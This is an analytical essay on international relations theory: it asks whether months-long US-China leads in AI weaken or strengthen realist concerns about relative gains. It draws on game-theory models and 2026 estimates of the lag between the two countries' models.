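# Do short-lived leads in AI weaken or sharpen rivalry between states?

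## Relative gains and the realist objection to cooperation

Realism, one of the main schools of thought in international relations, explains what states do largely by the power each one holds and the danger it sees in others. Realists expect a state to turn down an agreement that would benefit both sides if a rival stood to gain more from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusual case of this problem because the leading country has usually been only months ahead of the next. Some argue that nobody can turn so short a lead into lasting power, so a government has little reason to mind if its rival does somewhat better out of a deal, and the realist objection loses force. Others argue that brief leads make rivalry worse because they put governments in a hurry, tempt a state to attack while it still can, and may become decisive once AI systems do the work of AI research. Both views rest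 on a dispute over when states care about what their rivals gain, which scholars debated in the 1980s and 1990s with trade, arms control and the Cold War in mind.

### Anarchy and the comparison of gains

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean that no authority stands above states. Mearsheimer (1994) stresses in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that this has nothing to do with disorder. Two countries may trade peacefully for a century and still live in anarchy, because no court or police force could make either keep a promise. Mearsheimer adds four assumptions. Every state has some means of hurting the others. No state can be certain what the others intend, and intentions can change quickly. States want above all to survive. They reason strategically about how to do so, though on poor information and sometimes wrongly. Under these conditions, a state that lets a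 rival grow much stronger has nobody to call on if the rival turns hostile.

A government can measure an agreement in two ways. Absolute gains are what a state gets compared with having no agreement. Relative gains are how much more or less it gets than its rival. If a treaty adds 2 percent to one country's income and 4 percent to its rival's, both gain in absolute terms, but the first country loses relative to the second.

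Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is a founding text of modern realism, thought that anarchy pushes states to compare their gains with those of others. In a passage that the Open University's *Relative gains* reproduces, he wrote that states will pass up large absolute gains "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". This fear extends to purely commercial deals, since a richer country can pay for a larger army. *Relative gains* adds that lopsided trade can leave a country dependent on a partner who may later exploit that dependence. China and the United States have both worried about this with oil.

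The best-known statement of the objection is by the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that liberal writers on international institutions had misread what realists meant by anarchy. Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists", whose fundamental goal is to stop others from improving their relative position. He concluded that a state "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its ..." if it believes its partners are gaining more, however much it gains itself (quoted in Lieshout, 1992, *Neo-institutional realism*).

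### Keohane's reply

Grieco's main target was Robert Keohane, the leading liberal institutionalist. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted much of the realist starting point, including self-interested states and the lack of a world government, but tried to show that realist pessimism does not follow.

Much of Keohane's case depends on how he defines cooperation. He distinguishes it from harmony, in which each government's selfish policies already suit the others and no one needs to agree on anything. Governments cooperate when their policies conflict and they adjust them to one another. Cooperation in this sense requires a conflict of interest, so the existence of one is no evidence against cooperation. Keohane argues that governments can sustain cooperation through international regimes, the shared principles, rules and procedures that states accept in an area such as trade. Regimes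 are easier to maintain than to create, so one that a dominant power founded may outlast that power's dominance.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, describes the resulting divide, in which institutionalists assume that states focus mainly on absolute gains and structural realists like Waltz assume that they are largely concerned with relative gains. This contrast slightly oversimplifies Keohane's position, since he had noted in 1984 that governments may resist a mutually beneficial deal "if it helps others more than themselves". But he made the remark in passing, in a book about other obstacles to cooperation, whereas Grieco built a whole critique on the point.

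### Cheating and unequal gains

Realists have two easily confused reasons for doubting an agreement. One is fear of cheating. Both sides would benefit if both kept the agreement, but the rival may not keep it. The most serious form of cheating is breakout, which means secretly or openly leaving an agreement to gain a lead before others can respond.

States fear unequal gains from cooperation even when everyone is honest. Suppose two countries agree to pool a line of research and inspectors confirm that both comply fully, but one country has better factories for using the results. The balance of power shifts toward that country without any violation. Better monitoring cannot prevent this, but changing the terms so that the country falling behind gets more might help.

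Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, argue that institutions can help with unequal gains too. Several agreements are usually possible, each favouring a different party, and states may fail to settle on any of them unless something, such as an institution, makes one stand out. An institution can also give its members figures on one another's military spending and capacity, so that they can check whether gains even out over time. Keohane and Martin conclude that quarrels over distribution make institutions more important. This seems right about the bargaining, but it answers only part of Grieco's point, because a government that learns from accurate figures that its rival is pulling ahead has more reason to leave than it had before.

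### Grieco's formula

Grieco put the realist view of what a state wants into a short equation:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain from the agreement, W is its rival's gain, and U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for the difference between them, W − V. The coefficient k, the state's relative-gains sensitivity, is the weight it puts on that difference. When k is zero, the state considers only its own gain. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

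If a deal gives State A a gain of 6 and State B a gain of 10, the gap is 4. State A then values the deal at 6 − 4k, where k is the weight it gives to the gap.

| State A's k | Worth of the deal to State A | State A's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | accepts |
| 1 | 2 | accepts |
| 1.5 | 0 | indifferent |
| 2 | −2 | refuses |

State A therefore refuses once k exceeds 1.5, even though the deal would leave it 6 better off. (The rule that a state refuses when U falls below zero comes from Lieshout; Grieco did not state it.) In general, a state that gains less than its rival refuses when k is greater than V divided by W − V, its own gain divided by the gap. Large absolute gains therefore weaken the objection. If the deal were worth 60 and 64, with the same gap of 4, k would have to exceed 15 before State A refused. This fits Duncan Snidal's result, cited by Keohane and Martin, that relative gains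 are unlikely to have much effect on cooperation when the potential absolute gains are substantial or when more than two states are involved. The second condition is less reassuring in AI, to the extent that the contest is mainly between the United States and China.

Lieshout noticed that Grieco's equation allows some deals that his verbal rule forbids. With gains of 25 and 60 and a k of 0.7, U comes to 0.5, so the state signs even though its rival gets more than twice as much. Lieshout considered this a defect in the formula, but the formula seems more believable than the verbal rule, since states do sign unequal treaties. Lieshout also complained that Grieco neglected what happens without a deal. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more, because the alternative is worse. Measuring V against having no agreement accounts for this,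 provided that one is honest about how bad having no agreement would be.

A small transfer can be enough to rescue a deal. At a k of 2, State A refuses the split of 6 and 10. If State B hands over 0.4, the split becomes 6.4 and 9.6 and State A is indifferent. If State B hands over slightly more, State A accepts, and State B still keeps most of its advantage. The realist objection is therefore strongest where the parties cannot divide the gain or compensate for it in another way. A few months' advantage in a technology may not be as easy to hand over as money.

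When k is so large that only the gap matters, every dealing becomes zero-sum, because each side counts the other's gain as its own loss. States would then agree only to changes that left their relative positions the same. The Open University's *Zero-sum interactions* points out that even many realists do not take this extreme view. They expect concern about relative gains to be strong towards a powerful and hostile rival and weaker towards a less threatening state.

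### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Both camps rely on two simple games. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, which in an arms agreement would mean keeping to the limits or breaking them. The tables below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's result first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one talks, the talker goes free and the silent partner gets a heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences.

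| Prisoner's dilemma | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| State A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A does better by defecting whatever State B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if B defects. The same is true of State B, so both defect and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each from mutual cooperation.

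In the stag hunt, hunters have surrounded a stag and will eat well if all of them hold their places. If one hunter leaves to chase a passing rabbit, he eats a little, but the stag escapes and the others get nothing.

| Stag hunt | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| State A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat a partner who cooperates, so the only reason to defect is the suspicion that the other will. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, therefore expects cooperation to be more likely in a stag hunt, where assurance may be enough, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side is tempted to defect even if it fully trusts the other.

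Sensitivity to relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the numbers in the stag hunt are treated as amounts, Grieco's formula still values mutual cooperation at 4, because there is no gap between the two states. But defecting against a cooperator is now worth 3 + 2k, because the formula counts being ahead as a benefit. Once k passes 0.5, defecting is worth more than 4, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that would each have preferred joint restraint to any other outcome can therefore end up in a race only because each puts enough value on being ahead.

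The formula may overstate this for a state that is "defensive" in Grieco's sense, meaning that it dislikes being behind but does not care about being ahead. Such a state still faces a stag hunt, but cooperating alone becomes worse for it as k rises. To cooperate, it needs at least a 50% chance that the other side will too when k is 0, and at least a 75% chance when k is 1.

Institutionalists usually answer the prisoner's dilemma by pointing out that states deal with each other repeatedly. A government that expects to face the same rival for decades can respond to cheating by cheating in return, and that prospect may keep both honest. A high k, meaning strong concern for relative gains, weakens this argument as well. Suppose that a single defection ends cooperation for good. With the amounts in the table and no concern for relative gains, a state does better by cooperating if it values the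 next round at least half as much as the present one. With k at 1, it must value the next round at least four-fifths as much.

The answer also assumes there will be a next round. Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, objects that the model stops applying once either player can destroy the other. Much of the argument about AI is over whether a lead could ever give a state that power.

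### What a lead might make possible

A lead is how long one country has an AI capability before another does, usually measured in months. How much it matters for rivalry depends mainly on how it compares with conversion time, the time needed to turn a lead in AI into military or economic power that outlasts the lead. If conversion takes five years and the rival catches up in six months, the lead may bring prestige and some revenue but is unlikely to bring dominance. The extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, superiority great enough for one actor to dominate all others.

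Those who think a short lead could go that far usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or research automation, meaning the use of AI to do AI research and development. Research automation might let the leader widen a small gap before anyone closed it.

The prospect of such a shift could also lead a state to use force. A preventive attack, by arms or sabotage, is meant to stop a future shift of power. For example, a government might wreck a rival's half-built data centre because of what the rival could do with it in two years. A state launches a preemptive attack, by contrast, because it believes the other side is about to strike. The difference matters because a government can have a preventive motive to attack a rival that has no plans to attack anyone.

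None of this settles how large k is, and by the mid-1990s the better arguments on both sides were about the conditions that raise or lower it. Mearsheimer grants that states often cooperate, but within limits set by security competition. Keohane and Martin point out that he also accepts that relative gains matter less when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance when each side has nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Powell attributed the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to a fixed preference for being ahead. The length of a lead is one such constraint. If State B's extra 4 units will be gone before it can use them, k is close to zero for State A, and it can sign. But if State B could use those units within the year to disarm State A, or to start a run of automated research that State A could never match, k is high and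 State A would be unwise to sign. The dispute over AI is about whether short leads lower k or raise it.

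## How long national leads in AI last

A short lead can make a state more or less wary of its rival's gains, depending partly on how short the lead is and whether the follower ever overtakes the leader. Nearly all measurements compare the United States with China. Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, but one method put a Chinese model six weeks behind and another put the same model five months behind.

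### Lags in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures China's lag on each day as the time since the leading US model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag followed the March 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

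Epoch AI has compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This comes close to comparing China with the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed. From January to late May 2026, the best open models trailed by four months on average. The test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the scores on many random resamples of its data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of them. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the lag to six months.

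CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, and found it roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI estimated the models' abilities with a method from exam scoring. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compared the models' abilities with their release dates.

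DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 lagged by only about two months, while CAISI estimated eight. The estimates differed because they were based on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has kept private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, which would produce this pattern, although V4 may simply be weaker at that kind of software work. CAISI is a government body judging a rival country's model, but it committed to its set of tests in advance. Its estimate seems a better guide to V4's overall ability than DeepSeek's.

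### Why the score gap can close while the lag stays the same

Other figures compare scores instead of dates. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, found that the best US model was 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then shrank to 9% in May and 6% in June. After DeepSeek released another model in September, they put it at about 3%.

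These numbers and a lag of eight months can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose a test has a maximum score of 100 and the follower reaches every score exactly six months after the leader.

| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in score | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, year 1 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 6 |
| January, year 2 | 95 | 80 | 15 | 6 |
| July, year 2 | 98 | 95 | 3 | 6 |

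The score gap falls by 90% even though the follower is still just as far behind in time, because the leader can no longer raise its score. On a scale without a maximum, a constant time lag can hide a growing difference in capability.

Percentages can mislead even when a scale has no upper limit. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores about 158, a difference of about 5%, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so percentage differences between scores mean little. A gap in months is easier to interpret here because we can compare it directly with conversion time.

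### Kimi K3 and the estimates since July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. In one evaluator's tests of web-interface coding, it beat the leading American models at the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) recounts that US officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the American lead was six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, now wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* also reports his view. Only that spring, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* had concluded the opposite, based on CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek.

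Within days of the release, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 worked out the lag in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

| Method | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Age of US models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 |
| Age of US models with similar scores on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Distance between the two countries' trend lines on Epoch's index | about 6 |
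| Forecast time for Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counted from its launch | about 11 |

The first two rows differ because the indexes cover different tasks. More than half the weight in the Artificial Analysis index goes to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch's index also includes hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old US model. The Epoch score was the analyst's own calculation from early results, so it could still change by a few points.

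The last row gives a forward-looking lag, which is the time China will need to reach what the United States has now. In scaling01's forecast, that is about nine to 14 months. Nearly all the headline estimates are backward-looking and measure the time since the United States had what China has now. A government that wanted to know how long it would have a new capability to itself would need the forward-looking figure.

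The lag also depends on the skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI ran on Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks built around flaws in browser software, the same US models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The tests were few and preliminary, but two governments worried about each other would presumably care more about this gap than about one in web design. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

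Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after four American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the US lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had also guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*, with a minimum of four. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three months behind. All three estimates are informed judgements without a published method, and Zhang's is low compared with the broader tests.

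### A short lead can also be a lasting one

A country can stay in front for years even when its rival is only months behind. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model surpassed it until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 edged past it nine months later, in January 2026. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were about five points ahead of Kimi K2.5.

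Each capability therefore belongs to the leader alone for only some months, but the leader always has some capability that the follower lacks. Which of these facts matters more depends on what a state wants to do. For a weapons programme that takes years, the length of each exclusive period matters more, and seven months is too short. For finding flaws in another country's software, how long a country stays ahead overall matters more. An intelligence agency might exploit a flaw within days, and a country whose models are better at finding flaws year after year gets a new opportunity with every generation of models, even though no single opportunity lasts.

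The claim that the American lead has been unbroken is open to dispute. Stanford's index found that American and Chinese models had swapped places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. As with Kimi K3, the answer depends on the test, and the claim is strongest for broad measures of capability. Projections also differ. When scaling01 extended the trends of July 2026, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on Epoch's index. Neither projection accounts for changes in what Chinese labs can buy or copy.

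### How followers catch up

Followers have an advantage because they know a result is possible and can concentrate on the approaches that worked, while the leader has to try approaches that may fail.

Competitors can learn the details of an advance from published research. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in an openly available paper, and every competitor could build on it. Leading companies have since become more guarded about how they train their best models, so published research probably reveals less than it did.

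Open weights save a follower the cost of training a model from scratch. They currently give China limited help in catching up with the United States, because the strongest American models are closed. But they do help Chinese labs learn from one another. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier.

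Followers can also train on a rival's outputs through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers or demonstrations of tasks. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers need to pay the American model's provider for an expensive answer only once, because they can keep reusing it as training data.

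It is unclear how much of the catch-up distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also treats it as a partial explanation and points to Moonshot's work on training models at lower numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run. The Brookings view seems more plausible, because distillation cannot transfer all of the original model's abilities, and the developer still needs a capable base model and a lot of computing power.

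Distillation may also help explain why the lag stays short but doesn't disappear. A lab that learns from the leader's outputs has to wait for the leader to produce them. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on the technique could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

Hiring and theft are harder to measure because the people involved have little reason to publicise them. A researcher who changes employers knows which experiments failed, which papers rarely report. Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up. The weights are files, and anyone who copied them would have the leader's model at once, although they would still need enough chips to run it.

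### What could slow the followers

The main obstacle for Chinese labs is access to chips, to which Sullivan attributed most of the American lead. He said that China makes only about 4% as many as the US company Nvidia, and that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. If that is right, Chinese labs depend heavily on supplies that the US government can try to cut off. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of advanced computing power in data centres abroad.

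Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would stretch the time between its major models from six months to 12 or more, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose a lab's new model is always four months behind on the day it comes out. If the next model takes six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before that model arrives, and averages seven. If it takes 12 months, the lag grows to 16 and averages ten. A country with several strong labs can smooth this out, because the labs release models at different times. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

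Secrecy is the other obstacle to catching up. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to collect their models' outputs at scale, and a source told The Business Times that these safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.ai. But Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta once OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). All the leading developers would have to block distillation together, or else stop selling access to their best models and give up the revenue.

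Shortages also push labs to use resources more efficiently. In the same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. A few weeks of delays are not enough evidence to conclude that the gap is widening permanently.

### Unreleased models and national power

Every lag above starts on or near the date a model became public. Companies have stronger models before that date and sometimes hold them back for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, has argued that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models, as eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but they publish many of their best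 systems and appear to spend less time on safety testing, so the measured lag more likely understates the American lead than overstates it. Nobody outside the companies, including the rival government, knows by how much.

Even an exact figure for the lead would compare only the models themselves. A country's power also depends on how many copies of a model it can run and what it does with them. DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Measured by capacity to run models, the gap was wider than eight months suggests.

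The gap may be narrower in other respects. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how the leading American labs have concentrated their investment on models that need enormous computing power. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and government rather than to reach AGI. In the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and cheap models attract heavy use there. Still, a country whose best model is months behind could be level or ahead in using AI, and conversion time also depends on that.

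## The argument that short leads weaken the realist objection

The argument that a lead shorter than its conversion time gives a rival little reason to refuse a profitable agreement has four premises:

1. States care about relative gains because a rival can use its gains to harm them.
2. Doing serious harm takes time and usable force.
3. Leads in AI end before that time is up.
4. A lead today does not make tomorrow's lead larger.

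It follows that k, a state's relative-gains sensitivity, should be low when the gain is a lead in AI. This does not apply to lasting gains that an agreement on AI might include, such as chip factories, which a rival would still have after the lead had gone. The argument needs premise 4 because research automation might make a lead grow, and a lead too short to use could still be worth having if it grew.

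### Why a rival's gains matter

Premise 1 draws on the model in Powell's 1991 article. Powell asked when states that care only about their own absolute gains would still act as if they cared about the gap between their gains. In the model, two states first decide whether to cooperate in a way that benefits both, perhaps unequally. Either can later attack, and the one that gained more has better odds of winning. Fighting brings losses, and both states anticipate a possible attack when deciding whether to cooperate. If the losses are small enough to tempt the stronger side to attack, the weaker side rejects the unequal deal. If they are too large for war to be worth starting, the gap can't hurt either state and the deal becomes acceptable again.

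As an invented example, take the deal that gives State A 6 and State B 10. Suppose that each state also holds 50 units of something they could fight over, and that the winner of a war would take all 100. Without the deal, each has an even chance of winning. With it, State B's extra 4 units raise its chance to 70%, so war would bring it 70 units on average, minus the cost of fighting. For simplicity, assume State A avoids war by handing over just enough to make attacking pointless.

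| Cost of war to each side | What State B expects from war | What State A hands over | Worth of the deal to State A | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 15 | −9 | 3.75 |
| 14 | 56 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 53 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 20 or more | 50 or less | 0 | 6 | 0 |

State A has the same preferences in every row and never cares about State B's wealth for its own sake. The last column gives the k that an observer using Grieco's formula would infer from State A's behaviour. Once war costs 20, k is zero, even though State B still gains 4 more than State A. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller draws the same lesson from Powell's later work, that we should explain how much states care about relative gains, for example by how easy attack is compared with defence.

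Time can have the same effect as cost. State B's odds improve only if it can turn its 4 extra units into military strength before State A catches up. If it can't, its chance of winning stays at 50%, it would gain nothing from war however low the cost, and k is zero.

John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that relative gains matter most when they are cumulative, meaning that one gain helps a state make further gains. James Fearon modelled this formally in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In each round of his model, one state proposes a division of territory and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on what each side held in the previous round, because a state that has just gained land has not had time to exploit it. The model therefore has a conversion time of one round.

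The outcome depends on how much extra territory improves a state's odds of winning a war. Suppose the state receiving the proposals is risk-neutral and war costs little. If one more percentage point of territory adds less than one percentage point to the chance of winning, the two states move towards a stable division. If it adds more, each concession leads to a larger one.

Suppose one state starts with 55% of the territory and both states value the next round 90% as much as the present one. If each point of territory adds half a point to the odds, the larger state's share falls to about 52% after ten rounds. If each point adds two points, its share rises to 58% after ten rounds, and after a little over 30 rounds it can demand everything. According to premise 4, AI resembles the first case.

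Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the number of states also matters, because a state that falls slightly behind its partner may still pull ahead of everyone else. With a k of 2 and State B as its only rival, State A values the deal at −2. If there is also a State C that gets nothing, and State A weighs both gaps equally, it is 4 behind State B and 6 ahead of State C. That is an average lead of 1, so the deal is worth 8. Even if State A counts its lead over State C as zero, its average shortfall is only 2 and it still accepts.

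Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, gives two more reasons why states may lose by refusing to cooperate. Alliances shift when there are several great powers, so a state is unlikely to make itself much safer by cutting back economic cooperation. Economic conflict can also make a potential enemy more dangerous.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the relative-gains problem. In any case, if the United States compares itself only with China, State C no longer counts and the deal is again worth −2. The argument therefore has to rely on leads being hard to use.

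### Turning a lead into force

Fearon argues for premise 2 in detail in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

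A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack consisted of 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would succeed together only about 37% of the time. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the defender could worsen them with decoys. AGI might produce a much better plan, but its owner would still have little reason to trust an estimate of the plan's chance of success.

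A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems would probably disable its weapons only for a while. The attacker would then have to use physical force or overthrow the enemy's government before the enemy regained control. States can also make such attacks harder by disconnecting more of their nuclear systems from outside networks.

A perfect defence seems even less likely. An attacker can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small warheads into its rival's territory in advance, as traffickers do with drugs.

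He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent, so even an enormous lead in conventional forces may not be enough for that opponent to coerce it.

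Fearon's reasoning about the conquest of a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal is persuasive. It rests on how difficult conquest would be rather than on evidence about AGI, which doesn't exist yet, and he admits that he would have no answer to an AGI capable of effective mind control. He also expects states to respond to any threat to their arsenals with new weapons, which would be expensive and could create new dangers. Deterrence could therefore survive a lead in AI, but the period of the lead might not be calm.

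Converting an AI lead into military advantage takes time in conventional war too. If an AI system produces a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people still have to build factories, settle thousands of details of production and tactics, and train forces to use it. Different parts of the armed forces will want different things, and a better model can't resolve a dispute over funding by calculation.

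The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading technologies with many uses, such as electricity, throughout their economies, and that inventing them first matters less. He and Allan Dafoe have applied this reasoning to military power, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite their work for the view that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics may be progressing too slowly for AI to speed up their manufacture much in the near term. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly calls the contest a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI.

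If Ding is right, conversion time is long, which supports premise 2. But relative gains could still matter a lot. A government that believed him would worry less about a rival's six-month lead in models and more about agreements that helped the rival adopt AI throughout its economy, such as deals on chips, industrial software or the training of engineers. Countries gain and lose those advantages slowly. Such a government might reasonably have a k near zero for one part of an agreement and a high k for another.

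### Whether rivals catch up soon enough

Premise 3 compares conversion time with the forward-looking lag, which scaling01 estimated at about nine to 14 months for China. Even 14 months is short compared with a weapons programme that takes five or ten years.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed everyone that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has since reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

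Arbel and Tokson also reject the idea that an AI arms race has a finish line. In their view, a country could win a lasting victory only by permanently disabling its competitor, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or credibly threatening it with annihilation. Having a better model is not enough to do any of these.

The o1 example is less reassuring than it first appears, because OpenAI stayed ahead even though the technique spread in four months. The company had already announced o1's successor, o3, when R1 came out, and no Chinese model surpassed o3 until January 2026.

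Arbel and Tokson note that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. They attribute those leads to huge investment, industrial capacity and skills learned only on the job. They argue that AI differs because its advances spread through papers, access to models and the hiring of researchers. But leading AI companies train and run their models on chips made with extreme ultraviolet machines. Knowledge of how to build a model may leak within months while the capacity to run millions of copies stays with those who already have it. Premise 3 is therefore better supported for algorithms than for computing power.

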